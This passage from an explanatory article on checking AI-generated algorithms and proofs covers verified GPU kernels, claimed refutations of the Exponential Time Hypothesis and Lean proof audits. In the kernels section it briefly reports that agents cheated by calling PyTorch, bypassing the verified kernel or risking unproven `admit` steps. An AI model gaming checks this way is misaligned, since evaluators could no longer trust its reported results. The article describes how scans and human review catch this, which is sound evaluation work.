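AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. For 6 (110) and 3 (011), AND gives 2 and XOR gives 5. Half of 5, rounded down, is 2, so the formula gives 2 + 2 = 4, which is the correct rounded-down average. Testing every pair would take about 585 years at a billion pairs a second, but the proof takes only two lines. A 1 in the same position in both numbers counts twice in their sum, and a 1 in only one of them counts once, so a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b). Halving both sides and rounding down gives the agent's formula.

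Automatic solvers can do this kind of proof. The evaluator has the solver search for a pair of inputs on which the two programs differ, and the solver either finds one or proves that none exists. If the agent had written (a + b)/2 in 32 bits, the solver could return a = b = 2³¹, whose sum wraps round to zero. That program would still have passed a test that used only small numbers.

### GPU kernels with proofs

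Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, argue that no amount of testing is enough for kernels that language models write. A model could write a softmax that fails only when the input contains a particular value, which random tests would almost never include. KernelBench's check also accepted simpler faults, including a softmax kernel that skipped half its output and one that stored every number one place too far along.

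Agents running on Claude models wrote kernels in Kuiper, a language in which a program includes a precise statement of what it computes and a proof that the statement is true. For matrix multiplication, the statement is that every output entry equals the sum of the products of a row and a column. The kernel adds up those products in a loop, so the agent also supplies an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that after l steps, the running total equals the sum of the first l products. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each step adds the next product to both. After the last step, the total is the whole sum. Kuiper's verifier checks each part of this argument and then translates the program into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU code. One proof can cover many sizes, number formats and memory layouts.

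The agents produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. For some simple operations, such as ReLU, the proof guarantees the output down to the last bit. The paper gives their number as 14 in its text and 22 in its table. For the rest, including every matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax, the proof shows only that the kernel would give the right answer if it calculated with real numbers, without rounding.

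This is still a strong guarantee, because nobody could prove that a kernel returning only zeros computes softmax, however small the correct values are. But the proof puts no limit on rounding error. In one task, each output is the sum of about a million products, and the plain loop differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5, so it failed KernelBench's check. Kahan summation, which tracks the digits each addition loses, cut the largest difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same specification, so an evaluator who cares about accuracy still needs a tolerance.

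The proofs took considerable effort. Most of it went into building shared components, some of it with human guidance. Once those existed, each kernel took roughly 60 to 150 lines. A person reviewed every solution. A few technical steps still lack proofs. The evaluator also has to trust the verifier, the translation into CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and a small amount of unverified code that starts each kernel.

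The agents cheated here too. Early on, some of their solutions called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel. Kuiper's `admit` command accepts a step without proof, so Martínez and Sorensen scan the agents' code for it. The scan can't detect a specification that is too weak, which is one reason for the human review.

The main drawback for someone evaluating speedups is that these kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned code. Verified kernels can be fast, since Kuiper's developers have verified matrix multiplications that rival NVIDIA's own library. But most agents submit ordinary CUDA, which someone has to verify afterwards. Martínez and Sorensen report that ProofWright, a system for verifying such code, proved 74% of kernels for the same 100 tasks free of memory errors and interference between threads. It proved that the kernel computes the right function in only 14% of cases.

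### A gain no computer could measure

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule involves at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is ...". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the running time of any 3-SAT algorithm must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power δn, for some fixed δ above zero.

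In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies' algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which is a harder problem.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's algorithms with a small example. There are three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, the algorithm can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts. It replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then becomes 5 − 2T.

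At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also computes the line's slope there, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to find the true count of 5. With 100 switches, a clean split into two halves would cut the attempts from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 2⁵⁰. Hard problems never split so cleanly, and most of the difficulty lies in limiting the computation for the parts that remain connected.

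OpenAI's general bound on the running time is 2 to the power

C · n · ln ln n / √(ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that OpenAI doesn't state. This beats 2ⁿ only if √(ln n) is greater than C · ln ln n. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 2, n has to exceed about 10³². At that size ln n is about 74, and both sides of the comparison are about 8.6. With C = 3, n has to exceed 10¹²⁶, and with C = 10 it has to exceed 10³⁵¹⁷.

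The real constant is much worse. Dias and Lima traced it through the proof for formulas with a limited number of rules per switch. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the version of the algorithm with the better bound tries every setting when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules (usually called variables and clauses). An evaluator who timed it against brute force on any input that fits in a computer would therefore see no speedup.

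*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and attributes the figure to Anthropic. That figure needs qualifying. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that its bound in terms of the number of clauses, m, beats brute force only when log m exceeds 8,000. Majdoddin calculates that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the algorithm overtakes the best known ones at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or about 10¹⁰¹⁹². For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^(2.2 trillion) variables.

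Majdoddin improved the algorithm and lowered the first figure to about 2⁴²⁰, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid has an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Better engineering alone therefore won't make this approach practical.

The result matters because hundreds if not thousands of published limits on other algorithms relied on the hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that a weaker assumption can support the same kind of argument. This assumption rules out only running times of 2 to the power n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they do not contradict it.

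### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one in the announcement. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation on this point: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says."

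The running-time bound in OpenAI's paper contains ln ln n, while the theorem in Lean has the square of that, which gives a slower running time. Szeider read the Lean statement and found it a correct formulation of the intended result with the weaker bound. The weaker bound still disproves the hypothesis, so the Lean proof confirms the main claim but not the paper's exact bound. The difference can be large. If C were 1 in both formulas, the paper's bound would be better than 2ⁿ at practically any size, while the Lean bound would be worse than 2ⁿ from about 65 variables up to about 10²³⁹⁰.

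The two Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers give times for a model of an ordinary computer. The argument connecting the two was informal until Carlos Toledo, an outside replicator, published machine checks for it in November. Novaknown reports that Claude agents wrote the connecting proof and that a few steps are still in prose.

Anthropic used its own models to compare the Lean theorem with the paper. This comparison has the same weakness as letting one model write both a candidate and its re-solve. Anthropic keeps the file with the formal statement short so people can read it. An evaluator who can't follow the proof can still read the definitions and check what counts as a formula, a step and a correct answer.

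### Rebuilding a proof with two checkers

The evaluator should also confirm that the proof passes on a computer its author doesn't control. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so the number of operations needed to multiply n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but the exponent leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't predict a thousandfold speedup.

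*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of this proof. The auditors compiled the 592 Lean files the proof depends on, about 258,000 lines, with a fixed version of Lean's standard mathematics library. They ran none of OpenAI's build scripts, because a script could change what Lean checks.

The auditors then ran the result through two proof-checking programs, leanchecker and nanoda_bin, and both accepted the proof. The two are written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is less likely to affect the other. The auditors also looked for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and for added axioms, which could assume the conclusion. They found no `sorry`, and the only axioms were three that are standard in Lean.

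The rebuild confirms the theorem about growth. OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for matrices of a specific size, but the Lean proof doesn't include it, so an evaluator who wants to rely on that bound has to check the written argument.

The same paper's second result concerns how large a computation must be to detect repeated numbers in a list. OpenAI's Lean proof covers only a special kind of network, and the paper uses a prose argument to extend it to ordinary circuits. Go Check Yourself formalised that extension. A theorem that every circuit for a task must be large is trivially true if the definitions allow no circuit for that task, so the auditors also constructed a working circuit in Lean for every list size from one upwards. The definitions allow no circuit at size zero, but this is harmless because the theorem concerns only large lists.
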